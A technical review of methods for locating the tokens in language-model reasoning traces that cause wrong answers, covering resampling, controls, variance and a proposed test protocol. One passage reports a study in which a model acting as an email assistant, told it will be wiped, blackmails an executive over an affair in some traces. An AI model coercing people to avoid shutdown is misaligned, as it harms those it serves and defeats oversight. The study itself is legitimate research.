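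Pang and colleagues applied this to three versions of Qwen3-8B. One was trained on human-written explanations before reinforcement learning, and its forks were often task-related words, such as "different", "annual" and "operating income". The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, one alone and one with the explanations as hints, and their forks were more often general words like "but", "if" and "because". Pang and colleagues take this as evidence that the first version had learned the reasoning pattern the task requires.

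However, some of these forks provide little information about the reasoning. "Different" is the verdict, so replacing it with "consistent" will reverse the answer even if the model settled the question much earlier.

The rule also discards synonyms reliably only when the answer is stable, because it compares the continuations with a single greedy answer and samples none from the original token. If 30% of continuations reach the other answer whichever word the model uses, each synonym has about a 5% chance of passing the threshold by luck, and the chance of at least one false fork among 15 alternatives is 52%. If only 10% of continuations reach the other answer, that chance falls to 0.2%. Sampling ten continuations from the original token would show how often the answer changes without a substitution.

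As with cliff tokens, measuring the size of the change would also take new rollouts.

### Filtering by meaning

A filter can instead compare the wording of the substitute with the original before anyone looks at the answers. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, do this for whole sentences. They chose ten MATH problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one wrong trace for each. For every sentence S, they drew 100 rollouts with S kept and 100 from just before it, where the model writes a new sentence T. The importance of S is

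importance(S) = KL( p(answer | T in place of S, T ≉ S) ‖ p(answer | S kept) )

T ≉ S means that sentences T and S differ in meaning. To check this, Bogdan and colleagues convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep T only if its cosine similarity to S is below 0.8. This threshold was the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of resampled sentences pass.

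In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four binary digits for each 6, which gives 20, and its chance of success declined. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three binary digits. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance of success rose sharply. Across the traces, plans and expressions of doubt had higher importance than calculations and recalled facts.

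The filter does for sentences roughly what masking does for tokens, and it also removes rewordings. Let s be the share of resampled sentences that resemble the original. If these lead to the same answers as the original, the unfiltered importance is at most 1 − s times the filtered importance, because KL divergence is convex. For a sentence with s = 0.8, the unfiltered importance would be at most one-fifth of the filtered importance. Under this assumption, the unfiltered measure underestimates the importance of such sentences, whereas Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overestimate it.

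The filter can leave few rollouts to compare, and according to the paper, estimates become noisy when fewer than ten resampled sentences differ. They also become too high, because KL divergence can't be negative and every chance difference adds to it. With two possible answers and no real effect, the expected importance is roughly ½(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rollouts in the two arms. This is 0.01 with 100 rollouts in each arm, but 0.055 with 10 in one arm and 100 in the other, which is about what a real change in success rate from 34% to 50% would produce.

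KL divergence also doesn't show whether a sentence helped or hurt. To explain a wrong answer, one would keep the filter but compare success probabilities instead.

The filter may even discard the correction that matters. When factorising 1,092, the model wrote a 7 instead of a 3. Sentences that differ by one digit usually have very similar embeddings, so the filter would probably treat the corrected sentence as a rewording. The filter suits plans better than arithmetic, which may partly explain why calculations scored lower.

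### Tokens that a correct answer depends on

Single digits matter much more in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests tokens in correct traces. The model solves the GSM8K training problems with greedy decoding, and the method keeps only the correct solutions. At each position, it replaces the token with the model's second choice and continues greedily to an answer, then does the same with the third choice. The token counts as critical if both answers are wrong.

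These are not critical tokens in Lin and colleagues' sense. "Indispensable" would describe them better, since the solution fails without them.

Ruan and colleagues then trained five models on these tokens alone. They trained the high-entropy arm on the same share of tokens. The table gives average accuracy over 11 mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Indispensable tokens | Before training | Trained on all tokens | Trained on high-entropy tokens | Trained on indispensable tokens |
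|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5% | 43.3% | 49.3% | 50.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7% | 48.3% | 52.8% | 55.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 60.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 27.8% | 38.7% | 37.8% | 39.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.6% | 33.2% | 39.7% | 39.3% | 42.3% |

This training experiment is better controlled than those on critical, pivotal and cliff tokens because it matches the share of tokens used. It has no arm with random tokens, and part of the gain may come simply from training on fewer tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, choosing tokens by entropy or by how much attention they received gave 55.4% in both cases, 2.6 points above training on all tokens. Training on indispensable tokens raised the score by another 3.8 points.

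Numbers make up more than 80% of the indispensable tokens for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a digit in a correct calculation usually introduces an arithmetic mistake, and replacing the number in the final answer makes that answer wrong unless the model corrects itself. The test therefore mostly finds places where the model fails to correct a mistake the experimenter inserted.

Some of the tokens the method keeps may be false positives, because each substitute gets only one greedy continuation. Suppose a harmless change of wording leads to a wrong answer 20% of the time. If the two substitutes fail independently, both will fail at 4% of harmless tokens, which would be a large part of the 7–12% kept.

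Ruan and colleagues start from a correct trace and test whether a different token would have made it fail. To explain a failure, we need to start from a wrong trace and test whether a different token would have led to a correct answer. A digit that the model gets right 999 times in 1,000 can be indispensable to every correct solution, yet a mistake there would account for at most one failure in 1,000 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B gave its indispensable tokens an average probability of 0.905, almost the same as other tokens (0.904), so Ruan and colleagues' test doesn't single out positions where the model is likely to make a mistake.

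### Text the model would not have written

A model's second or third choice may be a token it would almost never produce. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this matters by comparing text the model could plausibly have written at that point (on-policy) with text it wouldn't have (off-policy).

In their main scenario, the model works as a company's email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to wipe it and finds evidence that he is having an affair. In some traces it decides to blackmail him. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause, and measured how much the blackmail rate changed. They wrote some sentences by hand and took the rest from a different model or from other traces by the same model. For the on-policy arm, they resampled at the chosen position and kept sentences with the intended meaning.

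The off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little, while resampled ones changed it much more and eliminated blackmail in some cases. The results were similar at randomly chosen positions. Macar and colleagues also checked the text immediately after each insertion, including in a second scenario about whistleblowing and on MATH problems. The table shows how often the model continued as if the sentence weren't there.

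| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, another context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that position | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

On mathematics, the order reverses, and the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. The paper suggests that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The evidence that hand edits understate an effect therefore comes from decision-making and may not apply to wrong answers in arithmetic.

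Resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. The handwritten "But wait, is this really the right approach?" could go almost anywhere, while the resampled "However, that's speculative" responds to the plan just before it. Sentences that an AI agent composed with access to the model's token probabilities also had less effect than resampled ones, which fits the idea that relevance matters as well as probability.

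Even with a good substitute, the original idea may come back, as "originally owed" shows. Macar and colleagues count the rounds of resampling it takes before an idea stops coming back. They then recalculate a sentence's importance using only rollouts in which its content never reappears.

This second step can exaggerate the token's effect when the sentence is a mistake, because it selects rollouts by what happens later. Suppose half of all rollouts make the same miscalculation and fail, whatever the flagged token was, and the other half succeed 60% of the time. Overall success is 30%. Discarding every rollout that repeats the miscalculation raises the measured success rate to 60%, although replacing the token had no effect.

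### Recovery from inserted mistakes

The reverse experiment puts a mistake into a correct trace and counts how often the model still reaches the right answer. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) ran it in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, using 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems that nine reasoning models had all solved. They cut each trace at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and made one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a false fact, random characters, a paraphrase of everything so far and a correct step from another model. The original model then continued eight times from each altered trace.

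Most models recovered nearly every time, and larger ones generally did best. The table shows accuracy on the logic problems when another model's wrong steps were inserted 30% of the way through, with a paragraph of the tested model's own reasoning between those steps.

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
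| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Some of the failures would have happened without the inserted steps. If a model solves a problem 70% of the time, it will probably solve it once, which puts the problem in the sample, but it would still fail 30% of new attempts with nothing inserted. This probably affects the smallest model most. The right baseline is the failure rate of continuations from the unaltered trace.

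The correct step from another model is a useful partial control because it is foreign text, like the wrong step, but contains no mistake. On the mathematics problems, a wrong step made QwQ-32B's reasoning 16% longer and a correct one made it 8% longer. The figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B were 10% and 1%. Some of the extra checking was therefore a reaction to unfamiliar text. In one example, the model responded to a correct step with "Wait", checked it and accepted it.

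Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it introduced no deliberate errors and a judge model rated 92–98% of sampled paraphrases as equivalent to the originals. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, but only about 8% did after a paraphrase. The rewriting had removed much of the hesitation, and the models continued in the same confident style. Rewording is therefore not always neutral, contrary to what a synonym filter assumes, though changing one word is a much smaller intervention than rewriting the whole trace.

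These recovery rates are far higher than the third of traces that recovered after one of the model's own cliff tokens, but the figures aren't comparable because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved. The kind of mistake may also matter. A model will often reject another model's wrong step, but when it checks its own work, it may well repeat a mistake it tends to make.

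### From an inserted token to a chosen one

A language model keeps no record of whether it sampled a token or an experimenter inserted it. So if an experimenter inserts a token that the model could have sampled, the rollouts follow the same distribution as if the model had sampled it, given the same prefix and sampling settings. Insertion can be a problem when the model would hardly ever sample the inserted token.

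A successful substitute shows that the model could still have reached the correct answer from that point. How often it would have done so also depends on how likely it was to write that substitute. In the debt example, "still" succeeds 90% of the time but adds only 1.8 percentage points to the success probability before the flagged token, because the model rarely writes it. "Paid" succeeds less often but adds 6 points because the model writes it more often. Experimenters who insert a chosen substitute should therefore report its probability alongside its success rate.

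A substitute that fails is weaker evidence, because another might have worked. To show that avoiding the flagged token wouldn't usually have helped, an experimenter needs to use masked replacement or test enough separate substitutes to cover most of the remaining probability. In this example, "originally" and "paid" together cover 95% of that probability. Testing only "originally" would cover 70% and miss every continuation that leads to the right answer.

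If inserting a mistake into a correct trace makes the model fail, that shows the mistake can cause a failure, but not that it caused any of the model's own failures. If the model recovers from the inserted mistake, a token it wrote in a different trace could still have caused a failure there. Testing that token requires keeping it in its original trace and comparing the rollouts with those from alternatives the model could plausibly have written at the same position.

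## Comparing the experiments: controls, statistics and scope

Ko and colleagues came closest to that test but ran theirs only at flagged positions. The other main experiments have different gaps. The table's "New rollouts" column shows whether the researchers tested a token with rollouts other than the ones that flagged it.

| Experiment | How tokens are flagged | Traces | Substitute | Control | New rollouts | Main result |
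|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | First token with no successes in 64 rollouts and under 5% afterwards | 200 wrong traces | Any other token (masked) | None | Only with the token replaced | 30% succeed after replacement |
| Shi and colleagues, wrong traces | No longer the top choice when the question is reworded | 100 wrong GSM8K traces | Alternative tokens | Random positions | Yes | Larger gain than at random positions |
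| Shi and colleagues, full system | The same, with the largest gap in probability | Greedy traces on five benchmarks | Ten options, including the original | Random positions | Yes | GSM8K: 88.2%, against 82.1% for random positions |
| Ko and colleagues | Drop in success above a noise-adjusted threshold | 358 traces with a flag | Free resampling | None at other positions | Yes | Average drop of 0.23 in wrong traces |
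| Shen and colleagues | Disagreement with a stronger model | New solutions | Stronger model's token | Random positions; opening only | Yes | 52.4% with 13% of tokens, against 20.1% with a random 15% |
| *Sparse but Critical* | Divergence between base and trained model | New solutions | Other model's token | Random positions, one direction only | Yes | Changing 7.8% of tokens raises accuracy from 8% to over 44% |
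| *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* | Training made the token less likely | New solutions | Trained model's token | Random positions | Yes | Swapping 8.8% gives 52.0%, against 52.6% for the trained model |
| Akgül and colleagues | The two models' top choices differ | New solutions | Trained model's token | Random token from the top 20 | Yes, one greedy run | Full recovery, guaranteed by the design |
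| Zhang and colleagues | The two models' top choices differ | New solutions | Trained model's token | Base model's greedy token | Yes | 18.4%, against 14.7% for the control |

The experiments that use tokens from a second model generate every solution from scratch and measure which tokens improve it, so they don't explain a particular failure. Only Shi et al. and Ko et al. started from traces that had already failed and measured success with and without the flagged token. Five of the nine experiments used random positions as controls, but none chose positions where the model was as uncertain as it was at the flagged ones.

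### What each control holds fixed

An experimenter can move the intervention to another position, or stay at the flagged position and change the token that goes in.

| Control | The same in both arms | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | Trace, type of replacement, number of rollouts | Place in the trace, the model's certainty, the flag |
| Position at a similar place in the trace | All of that, plus the amount of text left to write | The model's certainty, the flag |
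| Position with similar entropy | Trace, type of replacement, rough number of plausible alternatives | Place in the trace, the flag |
| Random substitute at the flagged position | Position and all the text before it | Which token goes in, and how plausible it is |
| Greedy token at the flagged position | Position, the text before it, and a plausible substitute | Which plausible token goes in |

Matching for place and entropy together leaves little besides the flag to explain a difference.

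The position of the replaced token matters because an earlier replacement gives the model more text to rewrite. Also measuring the success rate with the original token kept, at every control position, removes much of this problem. For example, if a harmless early token has a 30% success rate whether it is kept or replaced, the difference is zero, whereas the 30% after replacement would look like a recovery if it were the only measurement.

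The greedy token is a useful substitute when the model sampled an unlikely token, but it can't test a token that was already the greedy choice. Depending on the model, 38% to 82% of Ko and colleagues' cliff tokens were already greedy choices. For those tokens, the experimenter has to forbid the original or insert the model's second choice.

A plausible substitute may still lower accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* put the base model's tokens into the trained model's solutions, and accuracy fell even though most of the tokens were reasonable continuations and some were interchangeable with the originals to a human reader. Reading a substitute therefore isn't enough to establish that it is neutral, and a control token needs its own rollouts.

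Replacing a token may also help only because the model then writes more. For experiments that insert reasoning into a trace, Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes inserting an irrelevant passage of the same length as a control. With single tokens, it's simpler to report the average rollout length in each arm and apply the same length limit to both.

### Why certainty matters

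The seven models that Ko and colleagues studied each gave a probability above 99% to between 64% and 78% of all tokens, so most positions in a uniform random sample will contain such tokens.

Tokens that the model is nearly certain of make poor controls for either type of replacement. Suppose the model has written "6 × 8 =" and gives "48" a probability of 99.9%. If the experimenter forbids "48", the model has to write a wrong product or something odd, and the solution may well fail. If the experimenter resamples freely, the model almost always writes "48" again, so nothing changes.

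An invented example shows how this can make harmless flags look important. At every flagged token, the model had several good options, and replacing the token leaves the success rate at 30%. At 70% of the random positions, the next token is nearly certain, and forcing a different one lowers the success rate to 10%. The other 30% of random positions behave like the flagged ones, so replacement at random positions succeeds 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16% of the time. Replacing flagged tokens therefore has a success rate 14 points higher than the control, although none of the flagged tokens did any harm.

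Flags tend to fall on uncertain positions. Akgül and colleagues found that the base model's entropy was 7.6 to 12.6 times as high where the trained model preferred a different token as where the two agreed. But in *Sparse but Critical*, DAPO training also changed many predictions the base model had been confident about. Each flagged token therefore needs a control with similar uncertainty, and comparing every flag with the most uncertain tokens in the trace would be wrong.

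Shen and colleagues found that planning words made up 14.1% of the tokens on which their models disagreed most and 15.8% of the tokens with the highest entropy. The comparison is worth making because the model's uncertainty alone would produce a similar concentration of planning words.

Disagreement predicted wrong answers slightly better than entropy. Shen and colleagues scored each solution on each measure by averaging its 100 highest values, then measured how often a wrong solution scored higher than a right one. This happened 77% of the time with disagreement and 72% with entropy on MATH500, and 85% and 82% on GSM8K. A stronger model's probabilities seem to add some information about which solutions fail, but the weak model's uncertainty already provided most of the predictive power.

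Two positions can have the same entropy but very different alternatives to the most likely token. Entropy is 0.69 when a model gives two tokens 50% each, and also when it gives one token 93.5% and spreads the rest evenly over a thousand others. Forbidding the most likely token leaves one good alternative in the first case and a thousand unlikely ones in the second. It's therefore better to match flagged and control tokens on q, the probability of the token the model wrote, as well as on entropy. Matching on q also gives both groups the same limit on how far they can lower success, because a token can't lower it by more than 1 − q.

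Flagged tokens and their random controls may be different kinds of word even after matching. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, choosing positions by entropy favoured connecting words such as "Thus", while choosing them by the change in probability favoured more specifically mathematical tokens. With enough traces, an experimenter could compare flagged tokens with controls of the same kind, such as numbers with numbers and connecting words with connecting words.

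### More traces or more rollouts

Miller's warning against pooling answers to the same question also applies to rollouts from the same trace. His variance formula for benchmark questions works for traces too. With m traces and N rollouts from each, the variance of the average success rate is

variance = S²/m + mean(p(1 − p))/(mN)

Here S is the standard deviation of the true success probability across traces. S²/m is the error from testing only some of the traces the model could produce, and the other term is the error from estimating each success probability with a limited number of rollouts.

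For example, with 20 traces, 64 rollouts per trace, S = 0.3 and an average p(1 − p) of 0.16, the two terms are 0.09/20 = 0.0045 and 0.16/1,280 = 0.000125. Their sum, 0.004625, gives a standard error of 0.068. Treating the 1,280 rollouts as independent would give 0.014, about a fifth of the correct figure.

| Traces | Rollouts per trace | Total rollouts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64 | 1,280 | 0.068 |
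| 20 | 128 | 2,560 | 0.068 |
| 40 | 64 | 2,560 | 0.048 |
| 40 | 32 | 1,280 | 0.049 |
| 80 | 16 | 1,280 | 0.035 |

Doubling the rollouts changes the standard error only in the fourth decimal place, and even an unlimited number would leave it at 0.067. Doubling the traces cuts the error by almost a third. Spreading the original 1,280 rollouts over 80 traces nearly halves the error, although finding the additional flagged tokens may take a lot of work.

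An S of 0.3 is realistic. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, Ko and colleagues measured a difference of 0.27 between deleting and keeping the cliff token, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.39 from 27 traces. That width implies that the effect's standard deviation across traces was about 0.3.

The table applies to averages. A claim that a particular token caused a particular failure rests on a single trace, so the only way to reduce the error is to run more rollouts.

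Flagged tokens from the same trace aren't independent. If 20 traces supply five tokens each and the effects within a trace have a correlation of 0.6, the 100 tokens carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, or 100/(1 + 4 × 0.6). Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test in which many questions concern the same passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Ko and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only the first cliff token in each trace. When several traces come from the same problem, the problem should be the unit of analysis, as it is in Zhang and colleagues' intervals.

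Pairing the arms, by keeping and replacing a token in the same trace, usually makes the comparison more precise. Both success rates depend on that trace's difficulty, so subtracting them removes much of the variation between traces. Suppose S, the standard deviation of true success rates across traces, is 0.3 in each arm, and the two arms' true rates have a correlation of 0.9. With 20 traces and 64 rollouts per trace in each arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.034. It would be 0.096 if the arms used different traces.

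Pairing reduces the share of the error that comes from the traces, so the number of rollouts matters more. In this example, sampling noise accounts for about a fifth of the variance of the difference, compared with 3% of the variance of a single average. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found the same pattern across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On MATH500, with one answer per question, random variation in the answers usually produced more than twice as much standard error as the choice of questions.

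Adding rollouts eventually brings little benefit. If the ratio is exactly one half, increasing the number of answers per question from 1 to 16 cuts the total variance by 75%, but going from 16 to 64 cuts the remaining variance by only 15%. Comparisons between very similar arms need more answers per question. When Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, the ratio was about one sixth. With 64 answers per question, the standard error would still be 25% above its minimum.

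### What happens with only a few rollouts

Many researchers can't run 64 rollouts at each position. The same problem arises with process verifiers, which are models that score unfinished solutions. Their training labels are often success rates from a small number of rollouts. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses the errors in these labels.

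They showed that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the observed proportion is correct on average. They also proved that no other unbiased estimate based on the same rollouts has a lower variance. The labels are therefore noisy but unbiased, and reducing the noise requires information beyond those rollouts. With eight rollouts and a true success probability of one half, the standard error is 0.18, so a single label can easily be 0.2 too high or too low.

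Sun and colleagues get the extra information from the next step of the solution, where the success probability is the same on average. They combine the estimates from the two steps, which in a simulation made eight rollouts about as accurate as ten. When a verifier trained on the improved labels chose among 32 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, accuracy was 2.2 points higher than with the same method and ordinary labels, so noise in the ordinary labels had evidently lowered accuracy.

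The shortcut would be biased in tests of flagged tokens, however, because it assumes that the next step is a random draw. Experimenters select traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in those the next step is more likely to have been a bad one. Suppose the chance of success is 50% at some token, and the next step raises it to 80% or lowers it to 20% with equal probability. Among traces that fail, four in five took the step to 20%, so their average chance of success after that step is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 32%, rather than the true 50%. Rollouts for a flagged token should therefore start from its own prefix.

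A higher threshold is another way to deal with noise. Ko and colleagues counted how many cliff tokens they would have found with a base threshold above 0.1.

| Base threshold | Cliff tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 709 |
| 0.2 | 202 |
| 0.3 | 120 |
| 0.4 | 80 |

When the success probability at a position is near one half, a token that has no effect is about 40 times less likely to pass a threshold of 0.2 than one of 0.1. If about 290 of the 709 flags are false, as the earlier estimate suggests, fewer than ten of them would be among the 202 flags that remain at 0.2. But the higher threshold would also remove more than half of the real cliff tokens, and Ko and colleagues rejected it because it missed clear cases. Retesting every flag with new rollouts avoids that loss.

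### One model, one prompt, one set of sampling rules

A success probability depends on the model, the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. A token that ruins a solution for Llama-3.2-1B may be harmless for a larger model that would correct the error. Ko and colleagues used each developer's recommended temperature, which was 0.6 for the Llama models, 0.7 for Qwen and 1.0 for Gemma, so their comparisons between model families mix differences in the models with differences in the sampling.

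On AIME, the original traces in that experiment could run to 8,192 tokens, but each rollout stopped after 4,096. A rollout that needed more tokens would presumably count as a failure, so success rates near the start of a long trace may be too low.

Miller advises against removing sampling noise by always taking the most likely token (greedy decoding), unless the aim is to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, success rates on a set of true-or-false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every question into either a certain success or a certain failure, which triples the variance between questions.

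Greedy decoding can exaggerate the effect of a flagged token. Suppose success depends on choosing between two next words, and the token lowers the probability of the right one from 51% to 49%. The success rate then falls by two percentage points under normal sampling but from 100% to 0% under greedy decoding, which makes a nearly harmless token look decisive. This is a reason for caution with tests that draw a single greedy continuation after each substitution.

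### Which problems and models the evidence covers

All of these experiments need a way to grade the final answer. A numerical answer is easy to check, and a program can be run against test cases. An essay or a piece of advice has no agreed correct answer, so an experimenter would need a judge, whose errors would affect every success rate.

On multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time even after its reasoning has failed. Almost no token would therefore meet Lin and colleagues' definition of a critical token, which requires 64 failures in a row.

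The model also has to be able to solve the problem some of the time. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, accuracy on some AIME problems stayed at zero no matter how many tokens the trained model supplied. Such problems can't be used to tell a good flag from a bad one, and including them lowers the average accuracy in every arm.

Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics. Shen and colleagues report initial results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and name programming and agent tasks as future work. Most of the models are open and have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though *Sparse but Critical* used one with 32 billion. Researchers need open models for much of this work because they have to read token probabilities, forbid particular tokens and restart generation from any point. Ko and colleagues ran their Qwen models without the long reasoning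 mode. They leave open whether their findings hold for larger models, longer traces or other subjects.

Written tokens may also explain less when a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down. If the model has largely settled on an answer before writing the steps, changing one written token may not change the answer. Success probability would then stay flat along the trace. The test would correctly show that no written token was decisive, but it would not explain why the answer was wrong.

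### A test protocol

A test of whether a method finds tokens that caused failures could use 100 wrong traces, with one flagged token and two matched controls in each. Running 64 rollouts in each of three conditions at all three positions takes 576 rollouts per trace. If the positions are near the middle of a 300-token trace, these rollouts generate about 86,000 tokens, or 3% of what an exhaustive search would generate. If the effect varies between traces with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.03, and the test will detect a true difference of nine percentage points about 80% of the time.

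1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the model, prompt, temperature, length limit and answer checker, and use them for every rollout. Write down the flagging rule and the main comparison before looking at any results.
2. **Choose the problems.** Run the model 64 times on each problem from the beginning. Keep problems that it solves between 20% and 80% of the time, and save these success rates for comparison with a complete restart.
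3. **Collect the traces.** Generate one new trace per problem until 100 wrong ones contain a flag. Record how many wrong traces had no flag, because a method that explains only a tenth of failures should say so.
4. **Flag one token per trace.** If the method finds several, take the first or the highest-ranked, according to the rule from step 1.
5. **Pick two controls in the same trace.** Choose one before the flagged token and one after it, each within about a tenth of the trace's length. Match them as closely as possible for entropy and for the probability of the token that the model wrote. Where no close match exists, take a position from a similar place in another wrong trace.
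6. **Draw new rollouts.** At each of the three positions, run 64 rollouts from just before the token, 64 with the token kept and 64 with it forbidden. Discard any rollouts that helped to flag it.
7. **Check the arithmetic.** Compare the success rate from just before each token with q × p_keep + (1 − q) × p_replace. A gap much larger than the sampling error means that the settings differed between conditions.
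8. **Compare within each trace.** Subtract p_keep from p_replace at the flagged position, then subtract the average of the same difference at the two controls. Average the result over the 100 traces, and divide its standard deviation across traces by √100 to get the standard error.
9. **Report the alternatives.** Give the results for the earlier and later controls separately, along with the success rate of a complete restart, the average length of the rollouts in each arm and the probability of each flagged token.
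10. **Confirm individual tokens separately.** To name the tokens that caused particular failures, draw another 500 rollouts with each flagged token kept and 500 with it forbidden. Testing 100 tokens at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so use a level of 0.05% instead. With 500 rollouts per arm, a measured difference of about 0.10 is then enough.
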